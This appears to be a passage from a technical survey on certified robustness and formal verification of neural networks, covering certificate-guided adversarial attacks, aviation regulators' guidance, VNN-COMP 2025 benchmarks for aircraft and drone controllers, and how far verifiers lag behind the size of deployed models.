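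Correct certificates can also help attackers. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) built an attack that uses certified radii to guide its search. It found the closest adversarial examples 74 percent more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10 percent. These examples lie outside the certified radii, so the certificates remain correct, but Cullen and colleagues warn that releasing them can reduce security. Withholding certificates helps only if the attacker can't compute the radii, and Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.

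### Aircraft and drones

Mangal and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that few practitioners had adopted certified defences. Aircraft manufacturers have a particular reason to want proofs, because they need a regulator's approval. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), the European and American regulators, EASA and the FAA, have issued initial guidance on learned components. The objectives in this guidance include bounds on how well a network generalises to new data, verification against a formal specification, and evidence of stable behaviour in all the conditions the system is designed for. Certificates can help meet the last two objectives, but they do not bound the error rate on new data.

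An industry working group is working with EASA to develop a route to approval. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that formal verification cannot provide that route, because it needs access to the network's weights and becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. That figure is too low, since Tjeng and colleagues had verified a classifier with more than 100,000 ReLUs years earlier, although it had been trained in a way that made it easy to verify.

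The ACAS Xu proofs are the usual precedent, but they cover single advisories rather than whole encounters. In 2022, Bak and Tran analysed an early version of the compressed ACAS Xu networks in closed loop and found it unsafe.

Camera-based controllers need a different approach because small pixel changes to one photograph cannot produce all the views from a moving aircraft. For a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, researchers trained a second network, called a generator, to produce the camera image from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network with these four inputs.

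Kaulen and colleagues report that verifiers in VNN-COMP 2025 had to determine whether this network's steering output stays within a margin of a simple linear rule throughout a region of positions and headings. The three leading verifiers each settled at least 98 percent of the cases. Their proofs cover every image the generator can produce within the stated limits, but only tests can show whether real camera images are similar enough to the generated ones for the proofs to apply.

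Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. The verifiers checked that the estimate is stable when up to 16 sensor readings change, that it moves in the right direction as readings rise or fall, and that it stays in an expected range. The same three tools again settled at least 98 percent of the questions. The company offered these networks as a realistic use case for future aircraft, not as approved systems.

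Research on landing aids also uses statistical guarantees. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) enlarges the box that a detector draws around the runway. Conformal prediction uses labelled calibration images to set the margin so that the enlarged box contains the runway with a chosen probability. This guarantee holds on average over similar images, not for every image in a perturbation set.

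Stability proofs for drones apply to models of flight, some of which approximate other models. One VNN-COMP benchmark replaces a quadrotor's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them. Extending the proof to a real drone therefore requires two error bounds, one on how far the network deviates from the equations and one on how far the equations deviate from the drone's actual motion. Test flights can show that such a bound is too small, but a limited number of flights cannot prove that it is large enough.

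The program that runs the controller also needs checking. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, ranging from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave the correct answer for 11 percent of them and a wrong answer for 3 percent.

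### How far verifiers are from deployed models

Manino and colleagues say the best network verifiers can handle more than a million neurons for some robustness questions, but that anything beyond a few million is a challenge. Results from VNN-COMP 2025 show that size is only part of the difficulty.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | At least 98% |
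| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 4 | At least 98% |
| Component lifetime | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | At least 98% |
| Lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | At least 98% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% |

The lattice networks include by far the largest in the table, but they have only two inputs, so a verifier can easily split the input region into small pieces. The verifier α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the questions about the vision transformers open, even though their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow, with two or three layers, and the radius was only 1/255.

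ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, has about 86 million parameters. OpenVLA, an open robot-control model from 2024, has 7 billion. Kimi K2, an open language model from 2025, has about a trillion, which is about 13 million times as many as the larger transformer in the table. The organisers of VNN-COMP cite robot-control models like OpenVLA, which turn images and instructions into actions, as a reason for their work, but none of the 2025 benchmarks included one.

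For language, the competition's safeNLP benchmark covers only a small sentence classifier with 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. A proof about this classifier does not cover the steps that turn a sentence into those 30 numbers, so it does not by itself show that every harmless rewording gets the same answer.

Methods that avoid bound propagation can handle larger models. For example, the Lipschitz networks in *LipNeXt* have up to two billion parameters. Randomized smoothing needs no access to the weights, so it can certify a noisy version of a model available only through an online interface, but it takes thousands of forward passes for each input.

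*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) argues that computing a full certificate for every input is wasteful, because most inputs to a deployed system are clean. It proposes computing full certificates only for a small set of clean inputs and using them to calibrate a check that needs much less computation, which the system applies to all other inputs. The user chooses how often the check may fail. This limit holds on average over inputs like those in the calibration set, so passing the check does not prove robustness for an individual input.
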